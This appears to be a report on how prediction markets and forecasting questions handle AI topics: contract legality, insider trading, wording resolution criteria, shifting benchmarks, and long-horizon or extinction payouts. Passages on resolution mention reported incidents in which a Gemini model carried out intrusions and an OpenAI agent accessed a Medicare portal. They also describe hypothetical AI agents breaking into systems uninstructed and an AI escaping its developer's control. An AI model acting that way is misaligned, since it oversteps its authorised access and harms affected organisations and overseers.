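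The Senate's proposed ban would not affect the contracts on the fine and the AI bill. The mass-casualty contract would probably become illegal unless it excluded terrorism and war. Even a version limited to accidents might be illegal, depending on how courts read the ban on death contracts. UA.News' *US Senate approves bill banning bets on wars and death* describes that ban as covering the deaths of specific individuals, which suggests that a contract counting unnamed victims could remain legal.

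Under the Act, the legality of the break-in contract could depend more on the definition of terrorism. Press accounts do not list unlawful activity among the subjects the Act would ban, so the CFTC would still have discretion over contracts on ordinary computer crime. A contract on a break-in that counted as terrorism would be banned, and an exchange could no longer defend it by showing that its price was useful.

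### Traders who know the answer

An AI company's employees may know a model's release date weeks before the public does. Its safety staff may know test results that would settle a question about dangerous capabilities. If they trade on this information, the market price can become more accurate before any announcement, which helps a regulator decide whether to prepare for a new model.

Whether insider trading is fair depends partly on who pays for the information. Suppose an employee knows that a model will come out before the deadline, and an LMSR market with b = $100 has the probability at 30%. If she buys until the price reaches 95%, she makes $115.27 (own calculation). The sponsor may lose most of that, but it offered the subsidy to buy information. On an order book, the money comes from other traders, who thought their competitors had the same information they did.

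More liquidity also increases the reward for leaking. In the earlier example, where a $5,475 subsidy set b at about $7,900, the same trade would earn about $9,106 (own calculation). A sponsor who raises the subsidy so that outside researchers take a question seriously would also give the company's staff more reason to break their confidentiality agreements.

Anyone watching the market would learn less than the employee knows. If a safety tester saw a model fail an important test and bought contracts on a delayed release, the price would not show what had gone wrong, or even that a tester was the buyer. Warning a regulator would be much more useful, but it might put her at greater personal risk.

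The legal objection to insider trading is that the information usually belongs to someone else. US commodities law gives people more freedom than securities law to trade on what they know. For example, a farmer can hedge using knowledge of her own crop. But that freedom doesn't cover an employee who trades on her company's secrets in breach of a duty of confidence. The CFTC has warned that trading event contracts on inside information may violate federal law, and Kalshi has fined two traders for using confidential information and banned them for two years, UA.News reports.

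In the largest public case, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant, in April 2026 with using advance knowledge of a military operation in Venezuela to bet on Polymarket. They allege he bet about $33,000 and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled his trial for 7 December.

Some insiders can also change the answer. If a contract on a release by 31 March trades at 90 cents, a manager could spend $500 on 5,000 No contracts and then find a reason to delay the release until 1 April. She would make $4,500 (own calculation, assuming enough traders sell to her at 10 cents). The delay might cost the company very little, so the bet could easily be her main reason for it.

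For one category of event, the Commodity Exchange Act requires that the event be "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. A manager who can choose the release date would have difficulty meeting that condition, but the exchange may not know that she is one of its traders.

Questions about release dates and break-ins are especially exposed to manipulation because one person may be able to cause the event. Passing a bill takes a majority in both chambers, so a single trader has much less influence. But staff who work on legislation or enforcement can know the result early. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned in its comments on the June proposal that officials could exploit inside information. Its examples were geopolitical, but a regulator's lawyer who has drafted a fine would have the same advantage.

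New CFTC reporting rules should make such trades easier to trace. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data identifying traders and that reporting will move to the system used for futures from 29 January 2027. The rule applies to certain fully collateralised event contracts. Some of its requirements start in July 2027 or later (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

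Knowing a trader's identity helps investigators after a suspicious bet. To prevent the bet, an exchange would also have to know where she works and which contracts her job gives her inside information about. An AI company could provide a list of employees, but the list would probably omit outside testers, investors and friends. Traders can also stay anonymous on sites that don't require identity checks. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found six Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million from bets on the timing of US strikes on Iran, but nobody has established who owned them.

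### When the question is the leak

A prediction market question can reveal a secret before anyone trades on it. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's organisers wanted Manifold's market about it removed.

Critics who see the title of a market on an unpublished statement learn that the statement is coming and have time to prepare. The resolution criteria can reveal more. For example, if they require at least three heads of AI companies to sign, readers can guess whom the organisers have approached.

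The price can then influence the people it is about. An executive deciding whether to sign the statement might see a 15% chance of three company heads signing, conclude that her peers have refused, and refuse too. The forecast would look accurate partly because it had discouraged her. A high price could instead encourage her to sign by making it seem safe.

This is hard to prevent on Manifold, because questions are published without review and moderators see them no earlier than other users. Removing the question later does not make readers forget it, and might convince them that the rumour was true. On Metaculus, a reviewer could stop the question before publication, but its author would already have told the reviewer about the statement. The organisers could still ask a few people privately for a forecast, but there would be no public probability.

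Platforms can't remove a market just because its subject dislikes it. When the organisers of a statement ask a platform to remove a market about it, they intend to publish the statement anyway, so removal delays the news by a few weeks at most. An AI company could make the same request about a market on whether it is hiding a serious incident. The company may intend never to disclose the incident, and the market could be the first public sign that something went wrong.

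## Wording AI questions so that they can be settled

A market on whether an AI company is hiding a serious incident would be hard to settle. Someone would have to decide which incidents are serious and which sources are enough to prove that one happened. If the market's creator hasn't written this down in advance, traders have to bet partly on how the creator will judge the case later.

Published predictions about AI often leave out the definitions needed to score them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody knows how he will score the prediction in a year's time. Benaich does score his predictions,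 and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a definition of AGI that requires it to outperform the top 10% of specialists on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. Some of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts must be real disagreement about AI progress, but we can't tell how much without Benaich's definition.

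### From a worry to a question

Suppose an analyst asks, "Will AI become dangerous by 2028?" One reader might answer that it already is, because self-driving cars have killed people. Another might say no until AI threatens humanity as a whole. They might also disagree about whether "by 2028" includes 2028.

The analyst first needs to choose an event, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. Strangers can recognise a break-in more reliably than "danger", but this choice leaves out AI-designed weapons, fraud, a gradual loss of human control, and dangerous abilities that no system has used yet.

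AI agents may often break into systems without doing much harm, so the question writer needs a threshold for harm, such as a 24-hour interruption of service or $10 million in losses. A thousand small break-ins would then not count, and neither would one that an engineer stopped by luck after an hour.

Next, the question writer needs to decide which sources count. If she accepts only a government agency's confirmation, she may miss incidents that companies admit to but no agency investigates. If she accepts press reports, anonymous claims could settle the question. She might accept a public statement from the developer, the victim or a national cybersecurity agency, but she would still miss incidents that none of them disclose.

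The deadline should include a time zone, and it should separate the last day on which the event can happen from the last day on which someone can confirm it. Finally, she needs a fallback for cases where the sources contradict each other. The finished question might read:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), will an AI agent enter a computer system without the owner's permission, and without any person instructing it to, and cause an organisation other than its developer a service interruption of at least 24 hours or losses of at least $10 million? This resolves Yes if the developer, the affected organisation or a national cybersecurity agency confirms it publicly by 30 June 2028, and No otherwise. If these sources contradict one another, a majority of the three experts named below decides instead. If the experts cannot decide by 30 September 2028, the platform annuls the question.

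The fallback also has drawbacks, because it gives three people some discretion and annulment removes the most confusing cases from everyone's record. A new kind of AI accident could easily be one of those cases.

Narrowing the question this way makes a Yes much less likely. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI causes serious harm in 2027. Suppose also that such harm has a 40% chance of including an uninstructed break-in, that the break-in has a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, and that there is a 70% chance that someone confirms it in time. The finished question then has about a 4% chance of resolving Yes (own calculation with invented figures). A journalist who reported "4% chance that AI becomes dangerous" would understate the analyst's estimate of serious harm by a factor of seven.

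### A scale that ends at 16 hours

Questions about what AI can do can be based on test scores, but those scores may be unreliable for the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

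A question such as "Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of 2027?" could resolve differently for equally capable models, depending on how METR reports its results. If a model reached that level, METR might publish a figure with a warning attached, and the question could resolve Yes. METR might instead publish only "at least 16 hours", or nothing until it had written longer tasks, and the question could then resolve No.

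A published figure would be uncertain as well. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one approach suggests that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. On those figures, a reported 24 hours might be anywhere from about 10 to 24 (own calculation). In a discussion of the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, but a difference that small can decide how a question with a threshold resolves.

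A model's time horizon depends even more on the kind of work. METR mostly measured software and research tasks, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A model with a 24-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 14 to 36 minutes on those tasks (own calculation).

A question writer can avoid the 16-hour limit by choosing a lower threshold, but the best models may already have passed that threshold. The questions that remain, such as when a model anyone can download will reach eight hours, are less interesting.

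### Benchmarks that change

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. A question that required 90% on that tier would have needed 45 correct answers before the update and 39 after it (own calculation). Unless the question specified a version, either reading would be defensible. Rounding can matter too, since Epoch's figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the corrected tier was 97.6%, which OpenAI gives as 98%.

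OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved everything correctly could therefore score as low as 84% (own calculation). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score of 95% might reflect memory as much as skill.

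A question about a 95% score may still have an answer, because other people can still run the benchmark, but it may no longer be worth asking. If the criteria had named OpenAI's own reports as the source, there might be no further score to use.

Developers may stop reporting scores on a benchmark before a question about reaching a certain score closes. The question can name a successor benchmark, use the last published score, or be annulled in that case. A successor may be much harder, and using the last published score favors No. Annulment would deny credit to forecasters who correctly expected fast progress more often than to those who expected slow progress, because developers tend to lose interest in a benchmark once models get close to the top score.

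### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules of simple game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on it in September 2026. The question "Will an AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" could therefore resolve either way.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that treats every company's model alike. This harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

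Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as software that rival developers can't use, which is a good reason to prefer the Standard score when comparing companies. It's a weaker reason if the question is about what AI can do in the world, since a customer would presumably let the model remember what it had just tried. The question's author has to decide whether she wants to compare companies or measure what AI can do, preferably before either score exists.

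A question about whether an AI is "better than humans" also needs to define the human baseline. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Because the baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, beating it is harder than beating the typical person who tried.

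### Incidents that surface late

A Gemini model from Google carried out intrusions in May 2026, and an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Neither incident became public until September. If a platform had asked whether an AI agent would break into an outside system by 30 June, and had resolved the question using the evidence public on that date, it could have wrongly resolved it as No.

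One remedy is to ask only about what becomes public: "Will a developer or victim report such an intrusion by 30 June?" Anyone can settle this question on that date. But, as with a contract that settles on an official report, the probability could fall even as companies' agents became more dangerous, if the companies also became more secretive.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that an intrusion happens before the deadline, and half of all such intrusions become public by then. The question then has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, and after a No there is a 25% chance that an intrusion took place. If the platform waits another six months to resolve the question, and 80% of those intrusions are public by then, the chance of a Yes rises to 32% and the chance of a hidden intrusion after a No falls to 12% (own calculation with invented figures). A three-month wait would have been enough for the two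 incidents of 2026.

Waiting to settle a question ties up traders' money for longer. It also gives insiders more reason to trade, since an employee who knew about the June incident could have profited from Yes contracts only if the question had accepted proof that emerged in September.

A platform could also correct a wrong resolution once the right answer is known. This is easy enough if the platform only scores forecasts, but on an exchange the winners may have withdrawn their money long before then.

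### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

The best-known attempt to pin down AGI in a forecasting question has been open since January 2020. A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would first announce such a system. The early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not yet have the word "weakly" in its title. It requires a single system that can do four things:

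- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
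- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game.

In March 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick shared an argument by Stefan Schubert that AI had met every criterion except the game. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the argument was that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. These are three different models, so their combined results don't satisfy the "unified" rule. Blockchain.News also describes GPT-4's SAT result as about 75% accuracy, which isn't the same as beating 75% of students.

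The SAT criterion requires that a model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably exceeded that limit, but this is hard to check because developers rarely publish their training data. Newer models may be far better at mathematics yet less likely to meet the criterion.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because judges can concentrate on any weakness they find. In the traditional final, each of four judges questioned each program for 25 minutes, alongside a human, and a program had to fool half of them. If the judges couldn't tell a program from a person and had to guess, it would fool at least two of them only 69% of the time (own calculation), so it's hard to say what "reliably" passing means.

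A program can also fail by answering too well. Steve Worswick, who wrote a program that won the lesser bronze prize, pointed out that few people know the exact population of Norway, so a correct answer suggests a machine. A judge could also ask for something the developer's safety rules forbid, and recognise the program by its refusal. There is also no longer an official contest to consult, because the Loebner Prize ended after its 2019 contest, which had no judges.

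*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* claims that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, met the original intention of the game criterion but struggled with the exact challenge. Much of the dispute follows this pattern. People who read the criteria for their purpose think AI has met most of them, while people who read them literally can point to something missing each time.

The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly describes a qualifying system. The table shows how the median forecast has moved (the waiting times were calculated for this report).

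| When Metaculus showed the figure | Median date | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 years |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | about 22 months |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | about 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 24 months |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 25 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Between the dates in the first two rows, the median was at one point as early as 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. Metaculus's date moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, although AI improved quickly in that time. The most likely explanation is that many forecasters had stopped predicting AI progress and were predicting whether anyone would bother to run a suitable Turing test or prove what was in the training data.

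In October 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, about a month in the past, so it gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody updated. The rest presumably comes from people who expect a judge to look back and pick an earlier date.

### Who decides

Metaculus's staff have no stake in the answer to a question, but they have to apply its wording. In September 2021 a user opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, two years after the prize had last run. Staff resolved it as "Ambiguous" the following month, when five people had made forecasts. Some wordings leave the staff to set the standard themselves. *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* had 394 forecasters and a 70% forecast when it closed, but someone still had to decide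 what "credibly well" meant. Metaculus's question on stronger AGI requires a two-hour Turing test that is "well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins", as quoted by the Longterm Wiki.

On Manifold, a market's author decides how it resolves. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 would resolve Yes only if industry experts agreed that it had arrived. One trader refused to bet because such experts are biased, and asked for a test that anyone could check. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* has an even looser standard, a system that can learn and apply its intelligence "much like a human being". In November 2025 a moderator tied the market to another one about the year AGI will arrive. This gave traders a common standard, though some of them had bet before the change.

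Polymarket's token-holder votes have produced more expensive disputes. In March 2025, holders of the UMA token voted to resolve as Yes a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, although the two governments had not signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused to refund the traders who lost. Voters on the losing side of a UMA vote are penalized, so each has a reason to choose the answer she expects others to choose, even if she reads the rules differently. Voters could easily do this in a dispute over whether an AI agent acted "without instruction", because the phrase is open to interpretation.

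Expert panels understand such disputes better, but someone has to choose the experts. Under the early rules of the weakly general AI question, its author and two AI experts of his choice would settle any disagreement by majority vote, so he would need to persuade only one of them. Some question writers would prefer a standing council that gives its best estimate when there is no official figure, for example of how much the US government has spent on training AI models. That seems workable for amounts of money, but if the question is whether a system is dangerous, the answer might depend mostly on who sits on the council, and many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or have publicly taken sides.

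### What strict wording leaves behind

The most serious complaint about such careful wording is that it leads people to answer the wrong question. The analyst wanted to know whether AI would become dangerous but ended up asking about 24-hour interruptions. People quote the forecast date for weakly general AI as a forecast of AGI, though it may depend on an Atari game. A developer could meet the criteria by training one model specifically on pronoun puzzles, exam mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge* that would be little use for anything else. A system that could do most office work might fail to qualify because it refused a judge's request. Astral Codex Ten complains that markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

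Many strictly worded questions do miss the important thing, but a vague question doesn't measure it either, because each forecaster interprets it differently and nobody can tell afterwards who was right. Strict wording at least lets readers see what a question leaves out, such as small break-ins, and adjust for it.

An author can also let a question depend on a judgement and state whose judgement it is. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews her own predictions, including one that AI would be able to make a text adventure she considers as good as a particular classic. Readers who know her taste can learn something from her verdict. She also consulted two AI models on her scores. They rated a prediction about simple AI-made games as having probably come true, but she suspected that people had done more of the work than her wording allowed. Questions that depend on the author's judgement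 suit a personal record better than a market, where strangers would have to bet on her taste.

Another approach is to forecast whether a question's criteria match its title. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve after the Metaculus question does, when the market's creator judges whether the system that met the criteria is general enough to call AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded, for very small amounts of play money, so the figure means little. Still, a sponsor could attach a similar market to any important question for a fraction of the cost. Readers would then have both a probability for the strict wording and a rough idea of how far to trust the title.

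Some questions have no measurable version. An analyst may want to know whether a licensing law would reduce AI incidents, but no one can observe the world both with and without the law. Markets can't pay out on such a question, but an AI forecaster will answer it if she asks. The forecasting researchers Scott Alexander consulted weren't enthusiastic about simply asking one. No outcome would show whether the answer was right, so she would have to judge the system by its record on questions with strict resolution criteria.

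## Questions whose payout is distant, unusable or cancelled

Even a question with strict resolution criteria may not reward people for answering it well. A trader who predicts the outcome correctly may wait decades for her money, may not be alive to spend it, or may get only her stake back. In each case she has less reason to research the question, or to trade on what she already knows.

### Waiting ten years for a dollar

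Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and pays $1 in ten years if no government has nationalised an AI company by then. A trader who is certain of the outcome would earn about 1.06% a year. In a savings account that pays 4%, her 90 cents would grow to $1.33 (own calculation, like the other worked figures below unless a source is named).

She would pay at most 67.6 cents for the contract. The opposite contract, which pays only if a government nationalises a company, could therefore stay at 32 cents even if every trader were certain it was worthless. The table shows how quickly this mispricing grows as the payout gets further away, if savings pay 4% and the exchange pays no interest.

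| Years until the contract pays | Most that a trader who is certain would pay | Price at which a worthless contract can stay | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2¢ | 3.8¢ | 4 points |
| 2 | 92.5¢ | 7.5¢ | 8 points |
| 5 | 82.2¢ | 17.8¢ | 22 points |
| 10 | 67.6¢ | 32.4¢ | 48 points |
| 20 | 45.6¢ | 54.4¢ | No trade possible |

The last column applies to an order book, where the two traders' stakes add up to a dollar. In a savings account, that dollar would earn 48 cents over ten years, so both traders can expect to do better by betting only if their probabilities are at least 48 percentage points apart. The dollar would double in about 18 years. On a question that takes much longer than that to resolve, such as one about AI in 2100, even a trader certain of Yes and a trader certain of No would both prefer the savings account.

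Traders can sell before the deadline, so someone who expects news next year on a ten-year question doesn't have to wait ten years to be paid. But she needs a buyer, who will then have to wait the remaining nine years or find another buyer.

The wait for payout distorts prices most near 0 and 100 cents, where the two sides tie up very different amounts. At a price of 5 cents, a trader who thinks Yes is too cheap ties up 5 cents per contract, while one who thinks it is too expensive ties up 95. Only the first can earn a large return from a small pricing error, so low prices tend to be too high. High prices tend to be too low for the same reason. Maresca (2026) extends Antweiler's 2012 model of this effect in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* The extended model predicts a price of about 11 cents when the true chance is 5% and the market has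 two years to run.

Data from real markets support this. Page and Clemen studied over 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade and found that prices were reasonably accurate close to resolution. But with more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. At 4%, the trader would earn about 5% a year on the 90-cent contract and could reasonably buy it. However, the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who paid $500 for contracts now worth $250 earns interest on $250. Nobody guarantees the rate for ten years, either.

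### A two-year wait in simulated markets

When Maresca wrote, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and resolved under the new policies, so he simulated some. He ran 400 markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from the event's true probability. The traders didn't know that this probability was always 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset paying 4% a year and a riskier one with an expected return of 10%. Half the markets resolved after four days and half after two years, and half of each group paid interest on contracts.

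| Type of market | Average error in the final price | Share of wealth in contracts | Final gap between bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3¢ |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1¢ |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7¢ |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added only 0.72 points to the average error, about a tenth of what the model predicted, and interest removed roughly 83% of that increase. The wait had a much larger effect on participation. Without interest, traders in the two-year markets kept most of their money out of contracts. Interest brought most of it back, though it did not significantly narrow the final gap between bid and ask.

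Maresca suggests that earlier studies overstated the problem because some of the apparent mispricing arose from people knowing less about distant events. That is plausible, but his markets left out several reasons why people avoid distant questions. His traders were given good evidence, while a person has to decide whether a question that pays out in 2036 justifies a week of research. In trial runs, traders with a low tolerance for risk rarely bought contracts, so he removed them from the experiment. Each trader also had only one market to consider, whereas people on a real exchange can bet on that night's football instead of a distant AI question.

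The finding that paying interest attracts money seems likely to carry over to people, since it depends on simple arithmetic. The small pricing error is harder to rely on. It is also large relative to the probability of a rare event, since an average error of 2 percentage points is 40% of a 5% probability and 20 times a 0.1% probability.

### Bets on extinction

Interest can't help a trader who predicts human extinction, since she will never collect. One person may put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 30% and another at 0.1%, but a Yes contract is worthless to both, because it pays only when nobody is left to spend the money. The price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. (US exchanges may be legally barred from listing such a contract anyway.)

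Scored forecasts have the same defect. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09, while one who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is scored, so a forecaster who cares about her ranking should say 0%.

### Loans that survivors repay

One substitute is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists at the start of 2030. If safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, the pessimist comes out ahead on average only if the chance of extinction is above about 35%.

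The terms of a loan could in principle reveal a probability of extinction. Suppose a lender offers $1,000 for ten years when safe investments pay 4%. With no risk of extinction, a fair repayment would be $1,480. A lender who puts extinction at 1% needs $1,495, and a borrower who puts it at 20% would promise up to $1,850. If they settle on $1,650, the implied probability is about 10%, which is between their estimates.

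But repaying $1,650 amounts to taking a ten-year loan at 5.1% instead of 4%. Many people would accept those terms whatever they think about AI, because banks charge more. The lender also has to consider ordinary default, and a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. If the lender puts the chance of default at 10%, he needs about $1,660 and would refuse $1,650.

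The loan reveals honest beliefs only if repayment is otherwise certain and both people can borrow and save at the same rate. The borrower must also value having the money early, which she may not if she already has savings she could spend before the end. The method doesn't work for small risks, because an extinction risk of 0.1% a year changes the fair interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, and differences in creditworthiness between two borrowers usually change it by far more.

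### Warning signs

A market can instead ask about something that would probably happen before extinction, early enough for winners to spend their money. An example is whether an AI system will evade its developer's control for a week. A forecaster can combine the market's answer with her own estimates of what would follow:

P(extinction) = P(sign) × P(extinction if sign) + P(no sign) × P(extinction if no sign)

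Suppose the market gives an AI escape a 10% chance, and a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 20% after an escape and 0.5% without one. The total chance of extinction is then 2.45%. If she put extinction after an escape at 2%, the total would be 0.65%. The market provides only the chance of an escape, but the total in this example depends most on her estimate of extinction after one. Researchers can use conditional trees to break the step from escape to extinction into smaller ones, but the last step still ends in extinction, after which nobody could collect a payout.

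Traders will price a warning sign, such as an AI's escape, at the probability they believe if winnings would be as useful after it appears as otherwise. Someone who expects an escape to cause extinction within weeks, or to make money lose its value, has little reason to bet on it. Suppose she puts the chance of an escape at 10% and thinks that, if it happened, there is a 50% chance she could never use her winnings. A Yes contract that pays $1 is then worth 5 cents to her instead of 10, and it would be worth even less to someone who gave the escape the same odds but was more worried about what would follow.

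This kind of market also can't measure the risk of an attack that comes without warning. If companies learn to prevent the particular sign that people are betting on, its probability can fall while the risk stays the same.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and his co-authors proposed in 2021, can reward forecasters even if the event never happens. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster thinks the other group is competent and trying to be accurate, her best guess of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

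Karger and his co-authors first tried this method on questions with checkable answers, where forecasters rewarded this way did about as well as those rewarded for matching the outcomes. The researchers also used it to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody could check these estimates, because each country follows only one set of policies. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the evidence for methods of this kind as limited and mixed.

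The argument for honesty fails when a forecaster thinks she knows better than the other group. If she puts extinction at 10% but expects the others to say 1%, she does best by reporting 1%. If her reasons are obscure or unfashionable, they will never affect the published figure, although a few people may have the best evidence about an unusual risk. Forecasters could also settle on an obvious round number without thinking about the question.

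In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probabilities of existential risks and predicted what other participants would answer. Organisers can score the predictions about others immediately, and asking for both lets participants who disagree with the group record their real view. But journalists usually quote the participants' own probabilities, which nobody can reward for accuracy.

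The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion and incentives to persuade one another did little to close such gaps. An expert who wants to predict the superforecasters' answer should say about 0.38%, even if she is sure the true probability is eight times higher. A forecaster's answer can therefore depend mostly on which group she is asked to predict.

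### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that pays forecasters according to the last forecast made in it. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of stopping. If that chance is 2%, the market collects 50 forecasts on average.

The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment based on whether she moved the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was q₀, hers is q and the last is r, she receives

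b × [r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

This is the LMSR's reward with the final forecast in place of the outcome. With b = $100, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% gains $12.55 if the market ends at 30% and loses $7.72 if it ends at 5%. If everyone repeats 10%, nobody earns anything from this formula, so forecasters have no reason to agree to leave the forecast unchanged.

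Because the stop is random, forecasters don't know how close they are to the end. A forecaster who reported just before the last person could profit by misleading that person. But if many people with their own evidence follow her, a false report will have little effect on the final forecast, which should be closer to the truth than anyone's guess today. She then does best by reporting honestly, provided she expects the others to do so too.

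Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for rational forecasters who care only about their expected payment and start from the same prior beliefs. The proof also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Proofs of honesty for ordinary prediction markets rely on similar assumptions, but those markets have a real outcome to correct mistakes when the assumptions fail.

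Questions about human extinction from AI fit these assumptions badly. Most forecasters have read the same few arguments, so a mistake in one of them could affect every forecast, including the last. Experts and superforecasters kept disagreeing in the tournament, which suggests that they also start from different priors. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that very small probabilities of catastrophe may be hard to elicit.

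Such a market can also reward forecasters for colluding instead of forecasting honestly. A group could agree in advance to raise the forecast from 10% to 90% and hold it there. If the last forecaster went along, the person who raised it would earn $175.78 whether or not 90% was accurate. On an ordinary market, the group would expect to lose money once the answer was known.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes the harsher criticism that such a market is a bubble with no underlying value, so there is little reason to expect it to work. A market on whether scientific studies would replicate was right 75% of the time, and the organisers paid traders according to its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The paper discounts this apparent success because the traders had expected a normal payout when they bet.

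"Bubble" seems too strong a word for the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, since a group of independent, honest experts would have good reason to use the design. It is better suited to asking whether a licensing law would reduce incidents than to asking about extinction, if lawyers, engineers and economists each know something different. A sponsor could first test it on questions that will resolve, without telling participants which ones will.

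### Bets that may never count

Conditional markets seem to offer a simpler way to evaluate a law. Traders bet in one market on whether a serious AI incident will happen in 2028 if Congress passes an AI bill in 2027, and in another on whether one will happen if the bill fails. After Congress decides, the platform cancels the market whose condition was not met and refunds its traders.

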